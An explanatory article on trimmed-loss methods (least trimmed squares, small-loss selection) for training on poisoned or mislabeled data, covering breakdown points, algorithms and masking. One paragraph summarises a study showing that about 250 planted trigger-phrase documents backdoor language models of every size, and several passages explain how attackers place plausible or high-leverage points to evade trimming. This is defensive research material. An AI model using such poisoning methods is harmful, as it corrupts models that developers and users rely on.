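# Trimmed-loss and small-loss selection against poisoned and mislabeled training data

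## Corrupted training data and the idea of discarding the worst-fitted points

Trimmed-loss methods fit a model to data, an unknown part of which is wrong. They fit the model, discard the points it fits worst, refit it to the rest, and repeat. Statisticians first developed this procedure for regression, which predicts a number from one or more inputs, and called it least trimmed squares. Machine-learning researchers have since applied it to poisoned data, which an attacker has planted or altered, and to mislabeled data, such as photographs of cats labeled "dog". For neural networks, the usual name is small-loss selection.

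*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 62 training methods, cites reports that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong. Attackers usually control a smaller share of the data. According to *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), earlier work rarely considered poisoned shares above 20%, because someone who joins a crowdsourcing project or sends traffic over a network supplies only a small part of the data.

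### Why a few bad points matter

A loss function measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits each training point, and training means choosing θ to minimize the sum of these losses. In regression, the loss is usually the square of the residual, which is the observed response minus the model's prediction.

Least squares gives large errors a lot of weight because it squares them. Suppose ten people measure the same rod. Nine write down 10 cm and the tenth mistakenly writes 110 cm. The "model" is a single number, the estimated length. An estimate of 10 fits nine points perfectly and has a loss of 100² = 10,000 on the tenth. An estimate of 20 is wrong for every point, but its total loss is only 9 × 10² + 90² = 9,000, so least squares gives 20. One bad value can shift the estimate by any amount if it is large enough. If the tenth person had written 1,010 cm, the estimate would be 110 cm.

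The same thing happens in larger models. Most of them learn by stochastic gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps, each based on the slope of the loss on one point or a small batch. For squared loss, the slope grows with the residual. Averaging over a batch does not help much, because a single corrupted point can dominate the average (Haddock, Ma and Rebrova, 2026, *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*). A point with extreme input values also has extra influence on a regression line, which statisticians call leverage.

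Wrong labels do harm in classification, even though a label cannot be wrong by an arbitrary distance and the usual losses grow more slowly than squared loss. In an example from *Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (2026), logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, learned from 2,000 images to tell handwritten zeros from ones and reached 99.1% accuracy on test images. Flipping the labels of 20 training images, or 1%, cut this to 89.3%. A trimmed version that left out 5% of the training images reached 98.4%. It left out all 20 flipped images and about 80 correctly labeled ones, whose loss seems to have had little effect on accuracy. This is an easy case, since a zero labeled as a one is easy to spot.

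### Kinds of corruption

Random label errors replace the correct label with any of the wrong ones, all equally likely. Systematic errors always replace a given label with the same wrong one, so that every mislabeled automobile is labeled "airplane", for example. With ten classes and 40% of labels wrong, random errors put about 4.4% of the automobiles into each of the nine other classes, while 60% keep the correct label. Systematic errors put the whole 40% under "airplane". The correct label stops being the most common one at an error rate of 50% if the errors are systematic, but only at 90% if they are random.

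Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, found that systematic label errors sometimes hurt ordinary training much more than random ones. On a reduced set of handwritten digits with 30% of labels wrong, a small neural network reached 91.2% accuracy under random errors and 80.7% under systematic ones, compared with 92.8% when it trained on only the correctly labeled images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, the same rate of errors lowered accuracy from 90.7% to about 73.5% whether they were random or systematic.

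Real mistakes often depend on the individual example as well. A blurred photograph is more likely to get a wrong label than a sharp one. Song and colleagues call this instance-dependent noise and report that researchers have studied it less, because it is harder to model.

In regression, the mildest assumption is that some responses are wrong but all inputs are intact. *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (Bhatia, Jain and Kar, 2015) models each response as the true model's prediction plus a corruption term and, in some cases, small ordinary noise. The corruption term is zero for clean points and can take any value for the others. Wrong labels in image classification fit the same assumption, because the images are unchanged. The theory of trimming is strongest when only the responses or labels are corrupted.

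An attacker who can add whole points has more freedom. Jagielski and colleagues let the attacker choose both the inputs and the response of every planted point, within the range of the real data. Such points can have high leverage, and they need not look unusual. Other attackers control the inputs but not the labels. The US standards agency NIST, in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks, gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but anti-virus software assigns the label. NIST calls this clean-label poisoning, and it leaves no wrong label for the trimming method to find.

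### What the attacker knows and wants

*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between adaptive and oblivious adversaries. An adaptive adversary sees all the samples before choosing which ones to replace and with what. An oblivious adversary makes both choices before the samples are drawn, although it may know the algorithm and the distribution the samples will come from. Huber contamination is a still weaker variant, in which each point independently has a fixed chance of coming from a bad distribution chosen by the adversary. Canonne and colleagues note that if oblivious adversaries are weaker than adaptive ones for a given task, keeping the training data secret is a partial defense.

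In regression the difference can be very large. Bhatia and colleagues give a short argument that no algorithm can withstand an adaptive adversary who controls half of the responses. The adversary picks a second model and replaces half of the responses with exactly what that model predicts. Each model then fits half of the data equally well, so the data can't show which one is true.

The trick requires the adversary to know the inputs, since otherwise it cannot work out what the second model would predict. The limit of one half disappears when the adversary lacks that knowledge. d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, prove that an estimator can be consistent, meaning that its error goes to zero as the data grow, even when most responses are corrupted. Their estimator uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear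 for large ones, rather than trimming. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (2019) treats the same kind of adversary with hard thresholding, which keeps the points with the smallest residuals and drops the others.

These regression papers use "oblivious" more narrowly than Canonne and colleagues do. In Canonne and colleagues' definition, the adversary can plant whole points, inputs included, so it could place them along a second line without having seen any data. In the regression papers, it can only alter responses, and it does so without seeing the data. Their results for oblivious adversaries therefore provide little information about an attacker who writes his own data points.

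Attacks also differ in their aim. NIST distinguishes three:

- Availability attacks degrade the model on all inputs.
- Targeted attacks change its predictions on a small number of chosen inputs.
- Backdoor attacks teach it to give the attacker's chosen output whenever a trigger pattern is present, for instance a small patch in the corner of an image.

An availability attack usually shows up in the ordinary performance figures, while the other two can leave those figures almost unchanged. NIST lists trimmed loss functions as a defense against availability attacks but not against the other two, which suggests that the method is best suited to availability attacks.

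A backdoor can also need very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data contained 250 such documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. A share this small fits into any quota of points to discard, but trimming would remove the planted documents only if they were among the worst-fitted.

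### The trimmed loss

Let n be the number of training points, ℓᵢ(θ) the loss of point i under the model θ, and β the share of points to discard. The trimmed-loss objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{S:\,|S|=(1-\beta)n}\;\sum_{i\in S}\ell_i(\theta).$$

Ordinary training minimizes the total loss over all n points. Trimmed-loss training chooses both the model and a subset S of fixed size (1 − β)n to minimize the total loss on S. The discarded points do not contribute to this total, however badly the model fits them. Bhatia and colleagues, Jagielski and colleagues, and Shen and Sanghavi all start from this objective, with small differences in the loss.

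Trying every subset is infeasible, because there are about 17 trillion ways to leave 10 points out of 100. But if the model were known, the best subset would be the points with the smallest losses, and if the subset were known, finding the model would be ordinary training. The algorithms therefore alternate between fitting the model and choosing the subset. They fit a model, rank all the points by loss, keep the lowest (1 − β)n, and refit the model to those. Then they rank all the points again, including the discarded ones, so a point discarded by mistake can come back in.

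For the ten measurements of the rod, with β = 10%, one round is enough. The first fit is 20 cm, which gives the nine good values residuals of 10 cm and the bad one a residual of 90 cm. Discarding the bad value gives a second fit of 10 cm. If two people had written 110, discarding one value would have left the other in, and the estimate would have settled at about 21 cm.

Discarding the worst-fitted points is an idea as old as least squares. Legendre, in *On the Method of Least Squares*, an appendix to his 1805 work on the orbits of comets, recommended the method because it kept extreme errors "from exerting an undue influence". A few paragraphs later he added that if some errors were still too large to be admissible, the equations that produced them "will be rejected, as coming from too faulty experiments", and the remaining equations would determine the unknowns. This didn't require redoing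 the whole calculation, since the rejected equations' terms could be subtracted from the sums. Bhatia and colleagues put this passage at the head of their paper. Legendre described a single round of rejection and left the astronomer to judge which errors were inadmissible, whereas the modern versions fix in advance the number of points to discard and repeat the rejection step.

### Notation

The corrupted share of the whole training set is ε, and the discarded share is β. Natural errors or an attacker determine ε, which is usually unknown, while the person training the model chooses β. In the example with the handwritten zeros and ones, ε was 1% and β was 5%.

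The literature has no common notation, and α is especially easy to misread because it has a different meaning in each of four papers.

| Source | Symbol in the paper | Meaning | In terms of ε and β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues (the TORRENT algorithm) | α | corrupted share | ε |
| Jagielski and colleagues (the TRIM algorithm) | α = p/n | planted points per clean point | ε/(1 − ε) |
| Shen and Sanghavi (iterative trimmed loss minimization, ITLM) | α | kept fraction | 1 − β |
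| d'Orsi and colleagues | α | uncorrupted share | 1 − ε |

The TRIM ratio needs the most care because its n counts only the clean points. The attacker adds p more, so a ratio of 0.25 means that 20% of the combined set is poisoned. The paper mistakenly gives the poisoned share as n/N instead of p/N, where N is the size of the combined set.

### When the worst-fitted points are not the corrupted ones

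Trimmed-loss and small-loss selection assume that corrupted points fit badly. According to *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026), residual-based methods require that the corrupted labels be outliers and that the model have the right form, and trimming also requires knowing the corruption rate and the type of noise. Trimmed regression performed best in that paper's comparison under Gaussian noise.

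But the losses used to rank the points come from a model trained on the corrupted data. A bad point may already have shifted the model enough to lower its own loss, and an attacker who knows about the trimming can choose points that fit well from the start. This raises the questions of when repeated fitting and discarding reaches the model that the clean data alone would have given, and what happens when the corrupted points have low loss.

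## Least trimmed squares and the breakdown point

For linear regression with squared loss, minimizing the trimmed loss gives the least trimmed squares (LTS) estimator, introduced in *Least Median of Squares Regression* (Rousseeuw, 1984). Most earlier attempts to make least squares robust replaced the square with a function that grows more slowly, such as the absolute value, but still summed all n terms. Rousseeuw's main proposal keeps the squared residuals but minimizes their median instead of their sum. The same paper presents LTS as a variant that minimizes the sum of only the smallest squared residuals.

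Let xᵢ be the inputs of point i, written as a vector of p numbers that includes a constant 1 for the intercept, and let yᵢ be its response. A model θ has p coefficients and leaves the residual rᵢ(θ) = yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ. Sort the squared residuals from smallest to largest and write r²₍ₖ₎(θ) for the kth of them. The LTS estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{LTS}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{k=1}^{h} r^2_{(k)}(\theta).$$

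LTS keeps h = (1 − β)n points. With h = n, it is ordinary least squares. With h just above n/2, it uses little more than half of the data. The LTS estimate is always the ordinary least-squares fit to the h points it keeps, so the only difficulty is finding the right points.

### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupted points that can push an estimate arbitrarily far away. Hodges and Hampel developed the idea in 1967 and 1971, and Donoho and Huber proposed the version for finite samples in 1983, according to Zuo (2022), in *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator*. Let T(Z) be the estimate from a dataset Z of n points, and let Zₘ be any dataset that results from replacing m points of Z with arbitrary ones. Then

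$$\varepsilon^*(T,Z)=\min\Big\{\tfrac{m}{n}\;:\;\sup_{Z_m}\,\lVert T(Z_m)-T(Z)\rVert=\infty\Big\}.$$

The supremum covers every choice of inputs and responses for the new points, so the definition describes an adaptive adversary who can plant values of any size. As Rousseeuw points out, the definition contains no probability distribution, so it concerns only the worst case.

Ordinary least squares has the lowest possible breakdown point, 1/n for n training examples. Its coefficients are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X is the matrix of inputs and y the vector of responses. If an attacker adds t to a single response yⱼ, the coefficients shift by t(XᵀX)⁻¹xⱼ, which grows without bound as t increases.

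Extreme inputs also distort least squares estimates in real data. In *Least Trimmed Squares Regression with Missing Values and Cellwise Outliers*, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026) modeled cancer death rates in 3,047 US counties with five inputs, including the residents' median age. The file listed a median age of 400 years or more for some counties. Least squares found almost no effect of median age, with a coefficient of −0.01. When they removed the counties with extreme ages by hand, the coefficient became −0.61. Their own method, which extends LTS, gave −0.73 without manual cleaning.

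### Why trimming keeps the estimate bounded

Suppose an attacker replaces at most n − h points, the number LTS discards. At least h of the original points remain. Take any fixed model θ₀, such as the least-squares fit to the original data, and let C be its total squared loss on the original data. The loss of θ₀ on any h of the remaining original points is at most C, so its trimmed sum on the poisoned data is also at most C. The LTS estimate minimizes the trimmed sum, so its trimmed sum is at most C too. The attacker cannot change C because it depends only on the original data.

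A model very far from θ₀ has a trimmed loss above C. Its h best-fitted points include at most m planted ones, so at least h − m of them are clean, and h − m is at least 2h − n. If h ≥ (n + p)/2, that makes at least p clean points. We also assume that the clean points are in general position, meaning that any p of them determine all p coefficients. Then, for each group of p clean points, the loss on that group alone exceeds C once the model is beyond some distance from θ₀. There are finitely many such groups, so a single distance works for all of them, and the LTS estimate stays within it whatever the attacker plants.

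One more planted point is enough to break the estimator. If m = n − h + 1, only h − 1 clean points remain, and every set of h points contains a planted one. Consider a line with one input, and put all the planted points at input k and response k², where k is large. A line with a moderate slope and intercept misses them by about k², so its trimmed sum is at least of the order of k⁴. The line y = kx goes exactly through them and misses the clean points by distances of the order of k, so its trimmed sum is only of the order of k². For large k the steep line has the smaller sum, and k can be as large as the attacker likes. The breakdown point of LTS is therefore

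$$\varepsilon^*(\mathrm{LTS})=\frac{n-h+1}{n}\qquad\text{for } h\ge\frac{n+p}{2}.$$

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw give the same formula, although they count p without the intercept. If a fraction ε of the data is corrupted and LTS discards a fraction β, the LTS estimate stays bounded as long as ε ≤ β, for any β up to slightly less than one half.

A regression with n = 100 points and p = 5 coefficients (four inputs and an intercept) has (n + p)/2 = 52.5, so h must be at least 53. Keeping 53 points gives a breakdown point of 48/100, so the estimate withstands any 47 planted points, but 48 can break it. Keeping 75 points lowers the breakdown point to 26/100.

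Keeping fewer than 53 points does not help. With h = 51, the attacker needs only 47 planted points. Four clean points leave one degree of freedom in a model with five coefficients, so the attacker can choose an arbitrarily extreme model that passes through those four and place all 47 planted points on it. This model then has 51 residuals of exactly zero, and no other model can have a smaller trimmed sum.

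General position holds with probability one when the inputs come from a continuous distribution, but it often fails for yes-or-no inputs. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, warn that standard robust methods might ignore an input that is zero for 90% of the points and one for 10%. With β = 25%, LTS can discard every point where the input is one, even if those points are legitimate and there is no attack. The kept data then contain no information about that input's coefficient.

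### Why no method gets past one half

The breakdown point of LTS is just under one half with the best choice of h. No method can do meaningfully better against an adaptive adversary.

No method can limit its worst-case error when an attacker can forge half of the responses. In the rival-model attack that Bhatia and colleagues describe, half of the responses follow the true model θ and the forged half follow a rival θ′. The dataset would be the same if θ′ were true and the attacker had forged the other half. Any method must give the same answer in both cases, however much computing time it has, so in at least one of them its error is at least half the distance between θ and θ′. The attacker can choose θ′ as far from θ as desired, which makes the worst-case error unlimited. Ordinary noise in the responses doesn't change this, because the attacker can add the same kind of noise to the forged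 ones.

In fact the attacker needs slightly fewer than half of the points. The appendix to Rousseeuw's paper proves a ceiling for all regression-equivariant estimators. These are estimators whose answer shifts by v whenever every response yᵢ shifts by xᵢᵀv, as one would expect of a sensible regression method. The ceiling is

$$\varepsilon^*\le\frac{\lfloor (n-p)/2\rfloor+1}{n}.$$

The proof starts with a nonzero vector v for which xᵢᵀv = 0 at p − 1 of the clean points. These points have the same residuals under θ and θ + λv for every λ, so the attacker can leave them unchanged. The attacker takes half of the other n − p + 1 points, rounded up, and adds λxᵢᵀv to their responses. The resulting dataset differs from the original in one half of these points and from the fully shifted dataset in the other half. An estimator that withstood this many changes would have to stay close to both T(Z)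 and T(Z) + λv, which is impossible when λ is large.

For n = 100 and p = 5, there are 96 points to divide, and half of them is 48. LTS with h = 53 has a breakdown point of 48/100, so it reaches the upper bound.

The equivariance condition excludes trivial rules, such as one that always reports zero. Such a rule is useless, but it never breaks down under the definition because its answer never moves. The argument with two true models does not require this condition, because it measures the distance to the truth.

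### Leverage, the Huber loss and least median of squares

Using absolute values or the Huber loss instead of squares also leaves the breakdown point at 1/n, because both limit the influence of an extreme response but not of an extreme input.

The equation that the Huber estimate solves shows why. Let ψ(r) be the slope of the loss. It equals r for residuals between −c and c, and stays at c or −c beyond that. The estimate satisfies

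$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi(r_i)\,x_i=0.$$

Each residual contributes at most c, but the equation multiplies that contribution by the input. Suppose that 99 clean points have inputs between 0 and 1, and the attacker plants one point at input 100. Together the clean points can contribute at most 99c to the equation for the slope. If the line missed the planted point by c or more, that point would contribute 100c, and the sum could not be zero. The line must therefore pass within c of the planted point, whatever height the attacker gives it.

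LTS selects points only by their residuals. If h is between 51 and 99, the single planted point is harmless because LTS can leave it out. A point with extreme inputs that lies on the correct line stays in and makes the fit more precise. Hubert and colleagues call such points good leverage points, and those with extreme inputs that lie off the line bad leverage points.

When only the responses are corrupted, the Huber loss is a serious competitor to least trimmed squares because the attacker cannot create leverage. d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer used it in their result for data with mostly corrupted responses. When an attacker can write whole data points, the Huber loss has a breakdown point of 1/n, which is a strong argument against using it.

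Rousseeuw compared several estimators on simulated data. He drew 30 good points from a line with slope 1 and intercept 2, with inputs between 1 and 4 and a little noise, and added a cluster of 20 bad points around input 7 and response 2. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47. The Huber estimate and two refinements that reduce the weight of points with extreme inputs gave practically the same result. The breakdown point of those refinements is at most 1/(p + 1), or 33% for a line, which is less than the 40% of points that were bad here. Least median of squares gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09.

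In this example, good points had the largest least-squares residuals, so fitting the line once and discarding the worst-fitted points would have removed good data and kept the bad cluster. The LTS objective avoids this because it ranks the points by their residuals from the trimmed fit.

Bad leverage points can also be correct data from another population. Hubert and colleagues describe a regression on survey data for 56,744 stars, with one brightness measure as the response and eight other characteristics as inputs. Most of the stars appeared to follow a single trend when judged by their least-squares residuals. The LTS residuals, combined with a robust measure of how unusual the inputs were, revealed a large group of bad leverage points. These were giant stars, which behave differently from other stars.

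Least median of squares has almost the same breakdown point as LTS. For a line, it amounts to finding the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that covers half of the points. Its weakness is that it converges slowly. Its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) for LTS, so halving the error takes eight times as much data rather than four. In 1984 Rousseeuw thought the main disadvantage of LTS was having to sort the residuals, since computing time was scarce. According to Zuo, he has since come to prefer LTS.

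### A bounded estimate can still be badly wrong

The breakdown point measures how much contamination an estimator can tolerate before its error can grow without limit, but not how large the error can be below that level. Rousseeuw's simulation included the repeated median, an earlier method with a breakdown point of 50%. It estimated a slope of 0.30 when the true slope was 1. When he moved the bad cluster further down, the fitted line followed it slightly and then stopped. The method had not broken down, but its estimate was too inaccurate for most uses.

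LTS can fail in the same way. Suppose 60 correct measurements are spread evenly between 0 and 100, with a mean of 50, and an attacker adds 40 measurements of exactly 100. With h = 51, LTS keeps the 40 planted values and the 11 correct values nearest to them, because those 51 values are the most tightly packed. The estimate is about 98. If the attacker had planted the value 10,000 instead, LTS would have discarded all 40 planted values, and the estimate would have been between 42 and 58. Planting plausible values therefore does far more damage here than planting absurd ones, and attackers can use the same effect against regression models.

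The maxbias curve describes this kind of damage by giving, for each corrupted fraction ε, the largest error that planted points can cause. The breakdown point is only the value of ε at which this curve goes to infinity. In simulations by Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, the error of their method grew as they moved the corrupted values away from the clean ones, then fell once the values were far enough away to be recognizable.

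Their paper also addresses a limit in how the breakdown point counts corruption. LTS treats each data point as either clean or corrupted as a whole, but errors often affect single entries in a table. With 20 inputs and one response, each point has 21 entries. If each entry has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 66% of the points contain at least one wrong entry, which is more than LTS or any other method of this type can withstand. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw first repair suspicious entries among the inputs, then apply a version of LTS with a small penalty on large coefficients. They prove that this method has a breakdown point of (n − h + 1)/n, measured as the share of wrong entries in each column.

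Rousseeuw called a good breakdown point a necessary but not sufficient condition. An estimator with a low breakdown point is vulnerable to some simple attack, but subtle attacks may work even when the breakdown point is high.

### What trimming costs when the data are clean

A small h also makes the estimate less precise. Statisticians measure this loss of precision by the estimator's efficiency relative to least squares on clean data with normally distributed noise. An estimator with 50% efficiency needs twice as many points as least squares to reach the same precision.

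For large samples, Rousseeuw equates the efficiency of LTS with that of an estimator that gives full weight to residuals up to a cutoff q and none to larger ones. The cutoff, in standard deviations of the noise, is the value that a share β of normal residuals exceed in size. If φ is the standard normal density, the efficiency works out to

$$e(\beta)=(1-\beta)-2q\,\varphi(q).$$

| Discarded fraction β | Efficiency of LTS | Clean points needed to match least squares on 100 |
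|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72.1% | about 140 |
| 10% | 56.1% | about 180 |
| 25% | 27.6% | about 360 |
| 50% | 7.1% | about 1,400 |

The loss of efficiency is much larger than the share of discarded points. LTS with β = 25% has an efficiency of only 27.6%, whereas discarding a random quarter of the data would leave 75%. The first term in the formula, 1 − β, is the efficiency after random discarding. The second term arises because the kept points depend on the fit. If the fitted line moves up slightly, some points above it enter the kept set and some points below it drop out. The new set lies higher, so it fits the higher line better than the old set did. The trimmed sum therefore changes little when the line moves, and noise can shift the estimate more easily.

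A second step recovers most of the lost efficiency without changing the breakdown point. Hubert and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which uses the LTS fit to estimate the standard deviation of the noise. It then drops only the points whose residuals exceed about 2.24 standard deviations and fits least squares to the rest. On clean normal data this removes about 2.5% of the points instead of 25% or 50%. The cutoff is meaningful only if the shape of the noise distribution is known. Many practitioners also choose h = 0.75n from the start, accepting a breakdown point of about 25% in return for better precision.

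Trimming is harder to justify when there are more coefficients than points, as in genetic studies with thousands of measurements on a few hundred patients. LTS then needs a penalty on the size of the coefficients. *Non-asymptotic analysis of the performance of the penalized least trimmed squares* (Zuo, 2025) derives finite-sample error bounds for this version under normal noise and without contamination. The bounds contain the logarithm of the number of ways to choose the h kept points. If the discarded fraction is fixed, this logarithm grows in proportion to the number of points n, so the bounds do not shrink as n grows. They match the usual rate for penalized regression only when the logarithm is at most of order log p, where p is the number of coefficients, which in practice means discarding very few points. The bounds therefore do not establish how well the penalized estimator performs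 when 10% or 25% of the points are discarded.

### Computing the exact estimate

The trimmed sum can have several local minima, even in one dimension. For example, if three measurements are 0, three are 10, and h = 4, estimates of 2.5 and 7.5 each give a trimmed sum of 75, while the estimate of 5 between them gives 100. A method that only ever decreases the sum ends at one minimum or the other, depending on where it starts. The two are equally good in this symmetrical case, but in general one can be much worse.

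*On the Least Trimmed Squares Estimator* (Mount, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2012) describes LTS geometrically as finding the hyperplane that minimizes the sum of the h smallest squared residuals. Bernholt showed in 2006 that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in both the number of points n and the number of coefficients p. For a fixed p, exact algorithms solve on the order of nᵖ least-squares problems, which is about 10¹⁵ for 1,000 points and five coefficients.

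Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026) developed a faster exact method in *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares*. They solve a variant of the problem that adds a constant μ to the objective for each discarded point instead of fixing the number of discarded points in advance. The variant also includes a ridge penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. If the solution for some μ discards k points, it is also the best solution among all those that discard k points.

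Their algorithm uses branch and bound, picking a point and splitting the problem into three cases: the point is kept, lies too far above the model, or lies too far below it. For each case, the algorithm computes a lower limit on the objective. If that limit is higher than the objective value of a solution already found, the algorithm drops the case and all its subdivisions. Each case also restricts where the coefficients can lie, and the algorithm can drop the many combinations of cases that contradict each other.

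Earlier exact methods of this type could handle about 100 points and 10 coefficients. On simulated data with 5,000 points, the new solver found solutions guaranteed to be within 1% of the optimum in 49 seconds for 20 coefficients and about 12.5 minutes for 50.

These cases were favorable because only 10 of the 5,000 points (0.2%) were outliers, and the outliers were large compared with the noise. In tests with 2,000 points and 20 coefficients, the solver did worse with more than 15 outliers, a weaker ridge penalty or noisier data. When the signal had 20 times the variance of the noise instead of 50 times, it finished only one of ten datasets within an hour. On real data, it solved all seven smaller datasets in about two minutes or less, but none of the six larger ones, which had 323 to 3,848 points, within an hour. Poisoning 10% or 20% of a dataset with thousands of points would produce hundreds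 of outliers, far more than these tests covered.

Random search is the simplest alternative. It draws p points, fits a model exactly through them and computes the trimmed sum over all the data, repeating this many times so that at least one draw is likely to contain only clean points. *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates* (Salibian-Barrera and Yohai, 2006) reports that if 20% of the data are corrupted, a 99% chance of at least one clean draw requires 398 draws for 20 coefficients, more than 322,000 for 50 and more than 22 billion for 100.

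Most software therefore uses heuristics such as FAST-LTS, which improve each starting model by alternating between selecting points and refitting. Meng and colleagues compared an alternating heuristic with their exact solver on the 13 real datasets, with 5 to 20 outliers. The exact solver found a lower objective value in more than half of the cases. The difference exceeded 1% in more than a tenth of them and was about 30% in the worst case.

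A 30% gap would not by itself remove the protection against breakdown. The proof that LTS stays bounded compares its trimmed sum with the constant C, and it works equally well with 1.3C. The proof fails if the heuristic stops at a model whose trimmed sum is many times the optimum, and an attacker who chooses the planted points can try to cause this.

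## Alternating between selecting points and refitting

FAST-LTS, which Rousseeuw and Katrien Van Driessen published in 2006, is the most popular heuristic for least trimmed squares, according to Meng and colleagues. It starts from many different models and improves each with an operation called the concentration step. The step gets its name from a related algorithm, FAST-MCD, which estimates the center and spread of a cloud of points. Each step in FAST-MCD leaves a more concentrated set of kept points.

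### The concentration step

If the current model is θₜ, a concentration step does the following:

1. Compute the loss of all n points under θₜ, including those discarded in earlier rounds.
2. Let Sₜ be the h points with the smallest losses.
3. Fit a new model θₜ₊₁ to the points in Sₜ by ordinary least squares.

Neither selecting points nor refitting can raise the trimmed loss. Write L(S, θ) for the total loss of the model θ on the set S. Then

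$$L(S_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})\;\le\;L(S_t,\theta_{t+1})\;\le\;L(S_t,\theta_t).$$

The inequality on the right holds because θₜ₊₁ has the lowest possible loss on Sₜ. The one on the left holds because Sₜ₊₁ contains the h points with the smallest losses under θₜ₊₁, so no other set of h points has a smaller total loss. The outer terms are the trimmed losses of the new and old models.

The loop must also stop. The kept set determines the refitted model and therefore its trimmed loss, so no set can recur while the loss keeps falling. There are only finitely many sets of h points, so the loss stops falling after a finite number of rounds, and the algorithm ends there.

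*Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets* (Alfons, Croux and Gelper, 2013) gives the same pair of inequalities for LTS with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The argument doesn't require squared loss, so it covers any loss as long as each refit finds the exact minimum on the kept points. TRIM relies on the same property.

The loop is usually fast in practice, but the proof does not show this because the number of possible sets is very large. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (Pitsoulis and Zioutas, 2009) uses a similar loop that discards every point whose squared residual exceeds a fixed penalty. This loop usually stops after four or five rounds.

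### A five-point example

The proof guarantees that the loop stops, but the loop may stop at the wrong model. For example, the model could be a line through the origin, whose least-squares slope is Σxy/Σx², and the clean data could be the points (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8), which lie exactly on a line of slope 2. An attacker adds a fifth point. The algorithm starts from the least-squares fit to all five points and keeps four of them.

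| Point | Residual with poison at (5, 0), first slope 1.09 | Residual with poison at (10, 0), first slope 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.91 | 1.54 |
| (2, 4) | 1.82 | 3.08 |
| (3, 6) | 2.73 | 4.62 |
| (4, 8) | 3.64 | **6.15** |
| Poison | **−5.45** | −4.62 |

With the poison at (5, 0), the poison has the largest residual. The algorithm discards it, and the next slope is exactly 2.

With the poison at (10, 0), the clean point (4, 8) has the largest residual, so the algorithm discards it instead of the poison. The slope falls to about 0.25. Under this new line, (4, 8) has a residual of 7.02 and the poison has a residual of −2.46, so the algorithm selects the same four points again and stops. The trimmed loss fell from 54.4 to 49.1, but the line with slope 2 has a trimmed loss of zero, so it is still the exact LTS solution.

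The first round removes a poison at (x, 0) if x is below 7.5. If x is above 7.5, the first round removes (4, 8) instead, and no later round removes the poison.

### Leverage and masking

The more distant poison is further from the truth, yet it has the smaller residual, because it has more leverage. For a line through the origin, the leverage of point i is wᵢ = xᵢ²/Σxⱼ², a number between 0 and 1. If dᵢ is the point's vertical distance from the line that the other points alone would give, its residual in the full fit is

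$$r_i=(1-w_i)\,d_i.$$

The poison at (5, 0) is 10 units below the line through the clean points and has a leverage of 45%, which leaves a residual of 5.45. The poison at (10, 0) is 20 units below the line, but its leverage is 77%, so its residual is only 4.62.

An obvious correction is to account for leverage when ranking the points. Pitsoulis and Zioutas divide each residual by √(1 − wᵢ), where wᵢ is the point's leverage. The square of this adjusted residual is exactly how much the total squared loss would fall if one deleted the point and refitted the line. With the poison at (10, 0), the adjusted residuals are 9.6 for the poison and 6.6 for (4, 8), so the corrected ranking removes the poison.

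It fails if the attacker plants two points at (10, 0) and the algorithm keeps four of the six. Deleting one planted point changes little, because the other still keeps the line close to both. The planted points have adjusted residuals of only 3.5, compared with 7.2 for (4, 8) and 5.3 for (3, 6), so the algorithm would discard those two clean points instead. Statisticians call this masking, which happens when a group of bad points pulls the model so close to itself that none of them stands out.

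Masking also occurs without an attacker. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* describes 677 metal parts for television sets, each with nine measurements. Standard distances from the average part showed only a few isolated outliers. Distances based on FAST-MCD revealed a large group of outliers among parts 491 to 565, which the engineers traced to the production process.

Good points can look bad for the same reason, an effect statisticians call swamping. Pitsoulis and Zioutas give the example of yearly totals of telephone calls in Belgium from 1950 to 1973. The totals for 1964 to 1969 came from a different recording system and were far too high. They pull the least-squares line up so much that the correct totals for the last three years appear too low.

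### Bad fixed points

A fixed point of the algorithm is a model that a concentration step leaves unchanged. The slope of 0.25 in the example is a bad fixed point because it is far from the true slope. When the poison is at (5, 0), a slope of 0.72 is also a bad fixed point. Fitting a line to the poison and the three smallest clean points gives this slope, and (4, 8) has the largest residual under that line. The loop avoided this fixed point only because it started at 1.09. Any start between 0 and 0.89 would have led to it.

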